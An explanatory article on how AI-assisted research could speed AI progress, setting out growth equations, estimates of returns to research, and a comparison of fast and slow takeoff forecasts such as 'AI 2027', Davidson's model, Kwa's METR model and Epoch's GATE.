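# How much does automating AI research speed up AI progress? The numbers that separate fast and slow takeoff scenarios

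## What is the AI research feedback loop, and which numbers describe it?

The AI research feedback loop is the process by which AI systems help develop their successors. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas. If that help makes the next model better, and the better model helps more, each improvement can speed up the next. Some researchers expect takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, to last months, while others expect it to last decades. Much of this disagreement is about the values of a few quantities, several of which economists first defined to study innovation in general.

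People often call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. According to a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people use the phrase whenever models help build better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead study self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips.

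### Once round the loop

In the AI research feedback loop, a developer runs many copies of a trained model to do research alongside its human staff. Together they look for better ways to train models, such as a new network design, cleaner data or a procedure that wastes less computation. Each success raises algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less training compute (the computing power used to produce a model) to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

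Developers mostly use such savings to train better models. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, and capability rises with effective compute whichever of the two factors has grown. If a developer's methods become twice as efficient, it can therefore use its existing chips to train a model that would otherwise have needed twice as many. That model then helps with the next round of research. New methods can also feed back into research more directly, by reducing the compute needed to run finished models. The same chips can then run more copies, which adds AI researchers of the same ability.

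The inputs to AI research enter the loop at different points. Human researchers and AI labor supply the ideas and the work. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test those ideas, and it takes up a large share of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. Training compute and data then turn the improved methods into a model. AI labor needs chips too, so "compute" covers three uses: testing ideas, training models, and running AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates these uses and models only the chips that run AI researchers. A claim that compute will or will not hold back progress is hard to assess unless it specifies which use it means.

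AI labor is the input that could grow most abruptly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a test of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes a model that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

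Chips cannot multiply like that, because making new ones takes years of manufacturing and construction. Data might also limit progress. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, though developers already get around some of the shortage by training models on problems with checkable answers. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

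### Good's argument and the growth equation

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Good's conclusion does not follow if ideas get harder to find, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The machines may get better at research while the remaining research gets harder, and we can't tell from Good's argument which happens faster. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that language-model developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors documented the same pattern in fields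 from agriculture to computer chips, where keeping progress steady took more and more researchers.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two forces with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of running AI, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely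 many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last and slows down if it needs more.

The economist Charles Jones published a growth model in 1995 that states this in general form, and most analyses of the loop borrow it:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort, and the left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra effort buys. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed by 2^λ, so at λ = 1 twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1 they make less, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

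growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If the research staff stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency divides efficiency's growth rate by 2^β. When β = 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling.

As long as people do the research, companies can offset this by hiring more of them. Efficiency then grows at a steady rate if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. That ratio is r, the returns to research. Strictly, r counts doublings of *cumulative* effort, meaning all research done so far, but in steady growth the two double together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the ratio to Bloom and his co-authors. Decades of smooth progress are compatible with almost any value of r, because the field could have made up for a low r by hiring faster.

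Things change when AI does all the research, because effort then grows with efficiency itself. Chan and colleagues assume that it grows in proportion, E = kA for some constant k, so that doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates. If r = 1, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If r < 1, improvements still feed back into research, but each round takes longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. The full condition for self-sustaining acceleration has more terms, since AI does not yet do all the research and labor is only one of the inputs.

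The proportional step, E = kA, is the weakest in the derivation. It is natural when the cost of running a model falls, since half the cost means twice the copies. Applying it to gains in ability is much less natural, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable there. Tadepalli objects more strongly that treating researchers as interchangeable units implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that implication is wrong, a more capable model is worth more than any number of extra copies of the old one, and copies alone will run into tasks that none of them can do.

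### Two series of doublings

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the second takes 0.87, the third 0.76, and the fourth 0.66. The sum of these times is finite, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 units. If λ is 0.8 and β is still 1, then r = 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Efficiency still grows without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling.

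The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the pace also depends on λ and β separately. Eth and Davidson hold λ at 1 and let β vary. With an r of 1.2, each doubling then takes 11% less time than the one before, and an infinite series of doublings would take 9.2 times as long as the first. Tadepalli's version of the equation does not allow a λ above 1, since that would mean doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. It is therefore hard to turn a quoted r into dates without the other assumptions behind it.

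No real process could complete the accelerating series. In the example with β = 1, progress becomes ten times as fast only after efficiency has risen 100,000-fold, and a hundred times as fast only after it has risen ten-billion-fold. Long before that, some methods will have no waste left to remove. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs computations on a chip. If it already works at 50% efficiency, it can improve by at most a factor of two. Time also sets limits. If the first doubling takes six months, the sixth takes only three, and a single large training run can take that long or longer. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, and signals cross a chip at finite speed. As the process nears such limits, r must fall below 1. The infinity is therefore an artifact of the equation, but nobody knows how far off the limits are, and a real process might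 follow the series for a long stretch before reaching them.

### Three speedups that are easy to confuse

Headlines about AI "speeding up AI research" can refer to any of three numbers. Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI than without it. The software progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic efficiency grows with AI help than without it. Capability acceleration is how many times faster overall model capability grows than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. A common measure of overall capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

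A large labor uplift can produce only a small capability acceleration, because the effect shrinks at each step. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, uses the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more productive AI coding tools make the company's researchers. The simplest calculation, which treats all code as equally valuable, gives a factor of 2.8, though Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Research speeds up by less than this because the researchers still share the same chips for their experiments, so ideas have to wait to be tested. Using Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which weights labor at 55% and compute at 45%, Kwa converts the 2.8 uplift into a research speedup of about 1.8. Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of 3.5.

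Software is in turn only one source of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, and growth of 4.5 times is about 2.2, so effective compute doubles about 3.8 times a year. The ECI has risen roughly in line with these doublings. If AI made software progress 1.8 times as fast and compute growth stayed the same, the total would rise to about 5 doublings a year, and capability would grow about a third faster.

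| Step in the example | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Labor uplift | 2.8 |
| Software progress multiplier | 1.8 |
| Capability acceleration, training compute still growing 4.5 times a year | 1.3 |
| Capability acceleration, training compute growing only 2 times a year | 1.0 |

Slower growth in training compute can easily cancel the speedup, as the last row shows. If that growth slowed to a doubling each year, model capability would improve at about the same pace as before, even though researchers would be almost three times as productive.

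Capabilities can also improve faster because people had a good idea, even when AI contributes little to the research. The best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI labor can hardly explain it, since AI systems wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code as late as January 2025, by the company's figures.

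### Substitution and taste

The growth equation has a single term for research effort, so it doesn't show what happens when one input becomes plentiful and another does not. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In Kwa's examples, butter and margarine have a high elasticity because they replace each other easily, while left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

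When the elasticity of substitution between AI labor and experiment compute is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output. Suppose the two inputs matter equally, and AI labor grows a hundredfold while the chips stay fixed. At an elasticity of 1, output rises tenfold, and more labor would raise it further. At 0.5, output cannot double, however many AI researchers a company runs. The same reasoning applies to tasks within research. If AI can do most of them but not all, and the tasks cannot replace one another, the few left to people limit how fast research can go.

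One way to get more from a fixed number of chips is to run better experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Faster coding gets experiments running sooner, while better taste increases how much researchers learn from each one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, treats taste as the main driver of a possible software-only intelligence explosion. As AI labor grows, a project runs short of compute for experiments, and further gains in coding matter less. In the fastest takeoffs that the model simulates, improving taste is usually enough by itself to make each doubling of capability take less time than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find.

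### Months or decades

How long a takeoff lasts depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research, and on whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The elasticity of substitution and research taste largely determine the starting speed, because they determine how much millions of AI researchers can accomplish with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson put the present doubling time of AI efficiency at about six months and guess that full automation might cut it to one or two months. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether r is above 1, which the evidence does not yet show.

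Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff requires twenty doublings of efficiency, a millionfold gain, with chips fixed and β = 1. If the first doubling takes one month, all twenty take seven months at r = 1.2 and more than eight years at r = 0.8. If automation brings no initial jump and the first doubling takes six months, all twenty take three and a half years at r = 1.2 and fifty years at r = 0.8. In practice, companies would keep adding chips, which would shorten the fifty years, and limits on training time could stretch the seven months. The same equation gives both seven months and fifty years, with inputs that differ only in starting speed, by a factor of six, and in r, which is 1.2 in one case and 0.8 in the other.

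## What values do the fast and slow scenarios assume?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the numbers behind the story and forecasts superintelligence about a year after AI can do all of the company's coding. In the same month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which forecasts that AI will transform the economy over decades. Several models lie between these two. They differ in the size of the first jump in research speed, in what happens after it, and in the period that "takeoff" refers to.

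### Where each takeoff starts and ends

Kokotajlo and Lifland's first milestone is a superhuman coder. An AI company can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of this system as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. People still choose the experiments. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, also chooses the experiments. It matches the best human researcher in skill and has the same advantages in speed and number. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median one, this system is nine times as good as the best. The last milestone, superintelligence, must meet a similar standard on every cognitive task.

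Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, covers an earlier period. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate 100%. He expects superintelligence less than a year after that. Much of his three-year takeoff happens before AI can do all the research, so it is closer to the one-year takeoff in "AI 2027" than the difference in length suggests.

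In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from full automation of AI research. They set no endpoint and ask how many years of progress at the recent rate would fit into a single year. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, forecasts when AI will do 99% of AI research, which is roughly where Davidson and Houlden start. It leaves out what superhuman researchers might achieve afterwards.

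### The speedup at full automation

Kokotajlo and Lifland give each milestone a software progress multiplier: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. These numbers are mostly guesses based on other guesses and small surveys.

For the superhuman coder, they suppose that coding goes about a hundred times faster while experiments take as long to run as before. The gain comes from getting more out of the experiments:

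- The company can temporarily give all its chips to its most important project, because that team no longer leaves them idle while it writes code. This makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster.
- Researchers can find smaller experiments that answer the same question, for a factor of 1.2 to 2.
- AI coders can catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early, for another 1.2 to 2.
- Experiments can test more variables at once, which adds a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.
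- Copies of one model share blind spots, so the total shrinks by up to a fifth.

Multiplying these ranges gives a central value of 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. Extending the method to the superhuman AI researcher gives 417, which they reject as too high. They mention this as a reason to distrust the first result too.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25 comes from surveys instead. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated that with a tenth of their compute, they would work at 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute, and to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Someone who works thirty times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, so the net speedup is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making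 every worker as good as the best. Then they roughly halve the result to account for lost diversity, which gives 26. A separate survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies leads to 24 after similar adjustments. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5.

That factor comes from a survey of eight acquaintances of Kokotajlo and Lifland who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. Better research taste alone would account for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply 25 by 3.25 squared (about 10) to reach 250. A further factor of 8, which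 they call a rough estimate, gives 2,000. Every figure above 25 therefore extrapolates from a survey about differences between human researchers to abilities beyond any human's.

Davidson and Houlden use a lower and wider range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Their automated researchers are less capable. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system matches that person's ability and works thirty times as fast. They consider this closer to the superhuman coder, which has a multiplier of 5, than to the superhuman AI researcher. So at comparable levels of AI, their estimate of the initial speed-up is slightly higher than the one in "AI 2027".

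Kwa assumes a much smaller effect. In his model, people concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do, so automating a fraction f of the work multiplies effective labor by 1/(1−f), or by 100 at 99% automation. But he raises labor to a power that ranges from roughly 0.1 to 0.35, because extra researchers duplicate work and share the same chips. If compute stays the same, 100 times the labor makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Research output is still hundreds of times higher by 2035 in most of his simulations, but part of that increase comes from growth in compute and human staff and from automation beyond 99%.

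### How quickly returns diminish

To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with no AI help and no extra chips. Their medians are about 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, another 19 years to the superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to superintelligence. They then divide these times by multipliers that rise as AI advances. The 19 years of human work would take nine months at 25 times the speed and one month at 250 times. Their simulation gives a median of about four months for that step, and the 95-year step takes two months.

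These long human-only times depend on how quickly research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that ten years of work at 2025 staffing would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce the superhuman AI researcher. Going from ten to fifteen years is about 0.6 doublings of cumulative effort. The progress multiplier rises roughly fivefold over that period, or 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. This r measures doublings in the value of AI labor, so it is not quite the same as the r in the growth equation, which measures doublings of efficiency.

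If the step from median to best researcher took ten years instead of five, r would be about 2.3, and the next stage would require 60 years of human work instead of 19. At the same multipliers, a stage that takes four months would instead take about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this case, and their 80% interval for the 95-year stage runs from 2.4 years to a million.

Davidson's estimate of r fell from 2 in 2022 to a median of 1.2 in his 2025 work with Houlden, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. He starts from measured efficiency gains and adjusts for improvements in what models can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland think his adjustment is too small, because older methods could not achieve some new abilities however much compute they used.

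Forethought's model also includes a ceiling on how good software can get, which limits acceleration more than the median r suggests. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the level of software at full automation, and lower r by an equal step with each doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from the median of 1.2, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after efficiency has grown tenfold to a few hundredfold. Progress would therefore accelerate until that point and slow down afterward. In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump.

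They give a probability of about 60% that AI will make more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20% that it will make more than ten. Because they credit software with half of recent progress and hold compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. An initial speedup of 8 is enough for that, even with no further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one requires software to average twenty times its recent pace, which would take either an unusually large initial speedup or an r that stays well above 1.

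With Kwa's parameters and a fixed stock of chips, software progress cannot accelerate. Near full automation, a tenfold gain in efficiency shrinks the share of work left to people by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6, and the labor this adds has only a small exponent in the research equation. Even with every parameter at its most favorable value, the equivalent of r is about 0.8. Kwa chose several of these assumptions to be conservative, including that AI never automates the last task and that no task can substitute for another.

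### Experiment compute and taste

Three of the models make similar assumptions about how well labor can substitute for experiment compute, but the effects differ. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between the two to 1. Kwa also uses 1 but gives labor a small weight. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses about 0.87, so a fixed stock of chips eventually limits how much more labor can speed up research. That limit is very uncertain, with the modelers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor running from 2x to 201x. Kwa argues that using 0.87 instead of 1 would hardly change his dates, because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he covers.

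The fast scenarios differ more from the others in the value they assume for taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best people do. They also use taste to answer a common objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the whole. The objection is that research can at most double in speed if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. But if AI picks experiments that are three times as valuable, progress can triple even though each experiment takes as long as before.

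Kwa builds Amdahl's law into his model but includes no separate term for research taste. He regards early taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he ignores taste beyond the human level. This omission matters little for his own question, which is when AI will do nearly all of the research. For the period after that, however, it leaves out Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff. Kwa accepts that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste proves very valuable.

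### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecast

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the calculations behind "AI 2027" and gives a slower takeoff. It has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until an "Automated Coder" can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help until they approach the limits of what software can do.

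The new model predicts much smaller speedups before full automation. With central parameter values, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the older model. Smaller speedups from early automation account for about two of the five years. The older calculation left out the increasing difficulty of software progress, and it attributed large speedups to AI systems well short of a superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error. Slower growth in chips and staff adds another year, the need for experiment compute adds one more, and revised trends in coding ability explain the rest.

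With Lifland's parameters, when better taste is the only source of speedup after full automation, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. In the calculations behind "AI 2027", each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and in 17% they speed up at least as strongly as in "AI 2027". Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence within a few years because the company keeps adding chips.

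Lifland's simulations have a median of about five years from Automated Coder to superintelligence. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he gave his own median as two years and his 80th percentile as ten years or a little more. His forecast is shorter than the model's estimate mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half when the model was released, so both men's forecasts of a fast takeoff rest partly on factors outside their model.

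Subtracting one median forecast date from another can easily give the wrong takeoff length. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts in nearly every field are about three years apart, but his median for the time between them is 1.25 years. The distributions have long tails, and the median time between two events need not equal the difference between their median dates.

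The model also links early automation of coding to a fast takeoff. Lifland reasons that if AI automates coding soon, that step will have taken relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, and the remaining steps will probably need little too. Kokotajlo is less sure of the link because a late takeoff could also be fast. Far more chips would exist by then, and the first methods to work might be so wasteful that AI researchers could improve them very quickly.

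The 2026 updates moved the forecast dates earlier but did not make every part of the takeoff faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, which makes them more likely. The group's latest scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not intervene.

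### An older estimate of about three years

Davidson's 2023 model estimates how much the research loop and investment each contribute to a takeoff. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In a simple calculation, human investment raises effective compute about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A fuller simulation with some bottlenecks gives twelve years. When Davidson also lets AI automate research and the wider economy as it improves, the increase takes five years.

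Davidson then varied the uncertain inputs together, which lowered the median to 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations came in under 0.8 years and another tenth over 12.5. The median was 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research alone. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the same model, gives 3.6 years for the whole economy. Davidson's personal medians were three years for the economy and five for research tasks.

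Kwa and Davidson make similar assumptions about how much effective compute must grow to automate nearly all AI research, and neither assumes a sudden leap once AI can do most of the work. Kwa assumes that AI had automated a quarter to a half of AI research in January 2026, and his median date for 99% is in or near the second half of 2032. That is six to seven years for most of the increase in automation that Davidson's research takeoff covers. In Kwa's model, going from 50% to 99% requires effective compute to rise by a factor of between about a thousand and 240 million, a range that includes Davidson's 10,000.

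### Scenarios in which the loop matters less

GATE, a model of AI and the world economy that Epoch AI released in 2025, gives the research loop a smaller role. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that software research in GATE depends on how much of the world's output people invest in it, so better software does not directly lead to more research. GATE's default settings cap software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, while Davidson's model allows a trillionfold gain. A takeoff that needs a millionfold gain from software alone therefore cannot finish under GATE's default, whatever the value of r. Epoch AI does not claim that GATE predicts well near or beyond full automation, so the model does not provide a real forecast of takeoff length.

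Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for this emphasis in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argue that most of AI's value will come from using it throughout the economy, because research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in labor productivity. They also expect r to be near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experiment compute. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall soon, ending any software-only explosion before efficiency has risen tenfold. They suspect that AI research requires such a broad range of abilities that AI might automate many other jobs first.

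Takeoff could be fast even if most of AI's value eventually comes from work other than research. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it may, but think research could still produce enormous capabilities in a short time first. They also expect companies to automate AI research early, because they have strong reasons to do so and plenty of data from their own work. Only the claim about r, if true, would make takeoff slow.

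Erdil and Barnett don't give a takeoff length, but their argument implies that takeoff would last years. Suppose again that takeoff requires a millionfold gain in effective compute. A burst of software progress supplies the first factor of ten, leaving a factor of 100,000. Supplying all of that with more training compute would take nearly eight years at the recent growth rate of about 4.5 times a year, and about seventeen years if compute only doubled annually. Ordinary software progress would shorten both times.

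Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a progress multiplier or a value for r. They expect people and organizations to take decades to build products, adopt them and change how they work. A year of very fast software progress inside a company would be compatible with this view, as long as its effects on the rest of society came slowly. They disagree with "AI 2027" mainly about what would follow that progress, since in that scenario superintelligence changes the world almost at once.

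| Scenario | Speedup at full automation | Returns to research | Experiment compute | Research taste | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 25, rising to 2,000 | About 4, for the value of AI labor | Stock of chips fixed; slows research | Source of most gains above 25 | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Varies by simulation | With taste alone, doublings slow by 20% each in the median case | Grows; elasticity about 0.87 | Main driver | About 5 years in the model; 1.5 to 2 in its authors' own forecasts |
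| Davidson and Houlden (Forethought) | 2 to 32, median 8 | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Fixed; elasticity 1 | No separate term | No end point; 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in 1 year |
| Davidson, 2023 | Over 10 times the research effort | 2 | Grows with investment | No separate term | 2.9 to 3.6 years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
| Kwa (METR) | 1.6 to 5 at 99% automation (implied) | At most 0.8 (implied) | Grows; elasticity 1, with most of the weight | Omitted above human level | None given; 6 to 7 years to reach 99% automation |
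| Erdil and Barnett | None given | Near or below 1 | Major limit | None given | None given; implies many years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given | None given | None given | None given | None given for capabilities; decades for economic effects |

### Which parameter matters most

In the AI Futures Model, the length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI research taste improves as models become more capable. Lifland called this the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion in his interview with AXRP, and the model's sensitivity analysis supports this. It matters so much because its effect compounds with each doubling of research speed. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. If each takes 30% less time, as in "AI 2027", all ten take only 3.2 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes equally long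 in both cases, the slower takeoff lasts eight times as long.

The modelers disagree about this parameter. The AI Futures Project reports that, on the model's scale, Lifland raised his median from 2.1 to 2.3 in mid-2026, a co-author chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his at 3. How much a higher value shortens takeoff also depends on β, the difficulty exponent.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β is also influential, as is the amount of extra capability needed to automate more of the work. Both affect when AI reaches 99% automation, the only date he forecasts. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of his range, delays his median forecast only to 2034, because the numbers of chips and staff keep growing. In Davidson's 2023 model, the gap between 20% and 100% automation directly affects the length of takeoff. He considered a gap of anywhere from one to eight factors of ten plausible, which would mean a takeoff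 of two to sixteen years at a constant tenfold gain every two years.

A parameter can also affect when takeoff starts much more than how long it lasts. The AI Futures Model originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR points out in a note that changing one assumption, whether successive doublings of that length get easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

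## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

Researchers can estimate r, the returns to research, long before AI does all the research. When algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If a field's algorithms improve by 20% a year while its workforce grows by 10%, r is 2. Both rates are hard to measure in AI, and estimates of r range from about 0.3 to 4.

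### Falling research productivity outside AI

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as crop yields or chip density, by the number of researchers working on it. They found that it was falling almost everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, according to the paper's 2017 working version.

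Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity in chips fell by 7% a year, which gives a difficulty exponent (β) of 7/35, or 0.2. If twice the researchers make twice the progress (λ = 1), r is 5. Each researcher achieved less mainly because the industry hired so many, and difficulty grew more slowly in chips than in any other field in the study. For the whole economy, β is 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. Most of the crop estimates imply an r between 0.1 and 0.4, and data on individual companies imply 0.6 to 1.1. AI research could plausibly resemble chips or corn, so the average across other fields is weak evidence about its r.

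*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed the American data and got a similar r of about 0.25. It also found only weak evidence that the measured research effort had affected productivity at all. Effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate than either exponent, but only if one assumes that the researchers being counted caused the growth.

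### Estimates for software

Progress in computer chess is unusually well documented. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improves through a public system that tests proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing power, and measured effort by the number of tests per day. They estimated that r is about 0.8.

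Other fields have much thinner data, often just one average growth rate for the whole period. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published on both vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson report that this gave a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
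| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They advise particular caution about the resulting estimate. The reinforcement learning estimate measures savings in data instead of computing power, and the satisfiability and linear programming estimates mostly concern methods that do not use deep learning. Vision is the closest match to today's AI, though Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that puts language models at least as high. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses 1.25 as its default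 for software.

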